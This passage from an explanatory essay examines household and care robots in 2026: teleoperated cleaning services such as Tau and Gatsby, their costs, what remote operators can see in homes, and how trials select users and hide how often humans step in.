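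This 5-to-10-minute survey took place straight after a demonstration, so it shows what people hoped for, not how the robot would perform in use. The drawings of ideal robots that caregivers made for Stegner and Mutlu have much the same limitation.

Moxi, a one-armed wheeled robot from Diligent Robotics, carries supplies, medicines and laboratory samples around hospitals in the United States. A hospital has an advantage over a home because it can give a robot a list of departments and storerooms instead of leaving it to guess. If staff load the robot, the list only needs to include destinations. If the robot takes things from the shelves itself, the list must also include the contents of each bin, which change more often.

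Suppose a storeroom has 200 kinds of item, and staff move 2 percent of them each month without updating the robot's list of locations. After six months, 0.98⁶, or about 89 percent, would still be in the listed place, so the list would be wrong for about 23 items. A robot that reads the label on each bin would notice when an item was missing, but it would still have to find the item or ask. The cheapest solution may be to make one person responsible for updating the list whenever the shelves change.

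### Home robots in 2026

Robots that only have to get from one place to another are well ahead of those that have to handle household objects. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robots' abilities in 2026, concludes that companies already use autonomous navigation commercially, but that robots don't yet do most household tasks commercially. Hobbit's log had the same pattern in 2015.

Several companies now want to sell household work done by robots. They are betting that humanoids can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier machines struggled, according to Frandino's Reuters story on a cleaning service in San Francisco.

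GigaAI introduced a household humanoid called the SeeLight S1 in China in May 2026. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that one of these robots fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. A second worked on the laundry. Both were in a model apartment in Wuhan, despite the headline, with no family to leave shoes in the hallway or move the bread. The article also says that a first batch of 100 robots has entered household testing, and results from those homes would be much more informative. An expert it quotes thought the robots still had to get better at understanding people's various needs.

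There is more independent evidence about Tau Robotics, which cleans homes in San Francisco. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), chief executive Alex Koch says that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each robot from a central location with some help from AI. He says that vacuuming already works pretty well and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, doubts that the robots can do anything close to a useful job and says the company's videos might be sped up or show a carefully prepared room.

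A reporter from MIT Technology Review then booked a cleaning without at first saying they were a journalist. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled several times and left before the hour was over. Tau blamed heat, which it said had shut down the remote operator's equipment. It didn't charge for the visit and offered another. The second visit went better, but the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

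Goldberg was right that cleaning would be hard for the robots, but too pessimistic about whether they could do it at all. The dripping taps are the most interesting failure. If a remote operator was in control, that person knew that taps should be off, but may not have been able to see or hear the drip, or to feel through the robot's claw whether the tap was tight. The robot would then have failed at a simple task even with a human's common sense.

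Tau says that the robot can vacuum and mop without human help. For making beds and folding laundry, a pilot performs the movements and sensors send them to the robot to copy. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that Gatsby, another San Francisco service, which charges $150 a visit, said it had completed a fully autonomous cleaning in May, two months before Koch said that AI couldn't yet do this. Both companies have something to sell, and one successful visit could be compatible with both statements. To check these claims, an outside observer would have to watch several visits and count how often a person took over.

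### What a remote operator knows

Remote operation gives a robot a person's judgement immediately. An operator knows that a letter on the floor may be important, that a sleeping baby is a reason not to vacuum, and that a puddle by the refrigerator should be investigated as well as mopped up. The best current models also have much of this general household knowledge.

An operator steering the robot from an office doesn't know which drawer has the spoons, and on a first visit has to open drawers like anyone else. Someone who steers the same robot every week will learn the kitchen, but if the company assigns whoever is free, each operator has to start again, as new caregivers do with a resident's blankets. Notes about each home would help, but customers or operators would have to write them and keep them up to date.

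Who operates the robot could make a serious difference to Mrs Jones. Someone at a cleaning company could see through the robot's camera that she was unsteady, but would not know whether she always walked like that. Her daughter, driving a telepresence robot, might know at once, and a remote nurse with access to her earlier measurements might know even better. The operator's relationship with the person therefore matters at least as much as having a human in control.

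Remote operators are also expensive. If a robot needs a person all the time, the company pays for the robot plus an hour of labor for every hour of cleaning. If it needs a person for only 15 minutes in each hour, one operator could in theory cover four robots, but in practice fewer, because two robots may need help at the same time. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each Tau robot costs $50,000 to build. At the original price of $30 an hour, it would take almost 1,700 hours of cleaning to earn that back, not counting the operator's pay. Tau has since raised its prices to $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots, or $100 for a single visit.

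The company also uses recordings of the cleanings to train the models that are supposed to replace its operators. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports an estimate by the head of a data company that robotics firms spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. A customer who pays for a cleaning also supplies Tau with data it would otherwise have to buy.

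Such recordings may teach movement better than context. A video of an operator putting a mug on the top shelf shows a robot how to lift a mug, but the robot can't learn why the mug went there unless the video includes the customer explaining that the mug belonged to her father and nobody uses it.

### Who sees the home

A remote operator has to see the home to work in it, and the camera may also pick up prescriptions, bank letters, and people who don't expect to be seen. PYMNTS reports that Tau keeps its footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and that its terms give the company a perpetual, worldwide licence to use the footage. A right to deletion is useful, but the customer has to exercise it, and deletion may come too late if a model has already trained on the video. Gatsby promises to replace anything its robot breaks, but according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future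 is here, robots will clean your home for $150*, it hadn't fully explained what its remote operators can see or whether it stores video and maps.

1X's home robot, Neo, has the same problem, since a person in a headset can steer it through chores. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an assurance that 1X neither sells the data it collects to improve the robot nor uses it to profile customers, and that customers can opt out. That is reassuring about advertising, but a robot needs some kind of profile to remember how someone likes their eggs. 1X would have to keep that profile apart from its training data and let the customer see and correct it.

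The article also describes a Reddit user's fear that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a home while its owner was out. Nobody has reported this happening, but a robot, unlike a security camera, can open drawers.

Pictures from a simpler household robot have leaked in at least one documented case. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers labelling pictures for AI training had posted some of them in online groups. The pictures came from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and one showed a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the testers had agreed in writing to send it their video. Encryption wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the workers needed to see the pictures to do their jobs. Remote operators will also need to see what a robot's camera records, and they will see it live.

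In care facilities, a camera affects more people than the person who agreed to it. In the Canadian homes, relatives could call in at any hour, and some residents shared a room, so a roommate could end up on someone else's video call. Staff were afraid at first that families would watch them work and complain. A supervisor told Ren and colleagues that training had dealt with this fear. In one visit that Hung and colleagues describe, a relative watched a resident receiving care and thanked the employee, who found it motivating. The employee had made sure the resident's privacy was protected on camera. The robot could not detect what it shouldn't show, so protecting privacy also depended on someone in the room.

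### Selected users and missing counts

The people who try a robot are rarely the ones who would find it hardest to use. Hobbit's researchers excluded anyone whose cognitive impairment would have prevented them from understanding the robot, the Barcelona nursing home picked its healthier residents, and Tau started with selected applicants. All 18 residents in the Canadian study had dementia, but their relatives operated the robot for them.

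Helpers also make the robot harder to judge. If a caregiver rephrases a question before the robot answers it, an observer may record a successful conversation, even though the robot would fail with a resident who was alone. Removing the helpers would be unkind and sometimes dangerous, so researchers need to count the helpers' interventions instead.

For each hour a robot works, companies could publish how many minutes a person steered it, how often it stopped, what it broke, and how often the customer had to repeat an explanation from an earlier visit. This would be fairly easy, because their software presumably records when an operator takes control. The number of repeated explanations would be the most direct measure of whether the robot is learning about the home. A single success, such as the espresso that Sunday Robotics' Memo made in Mountain View, can't provide these figures.

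Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026, but that is enough for a first table of failures. If 20 of 200 visits had ended early, for example, the true rate would probably be between 6 and 15 percent, which is precise enough for a customer deciding whether to stay home and supervise.
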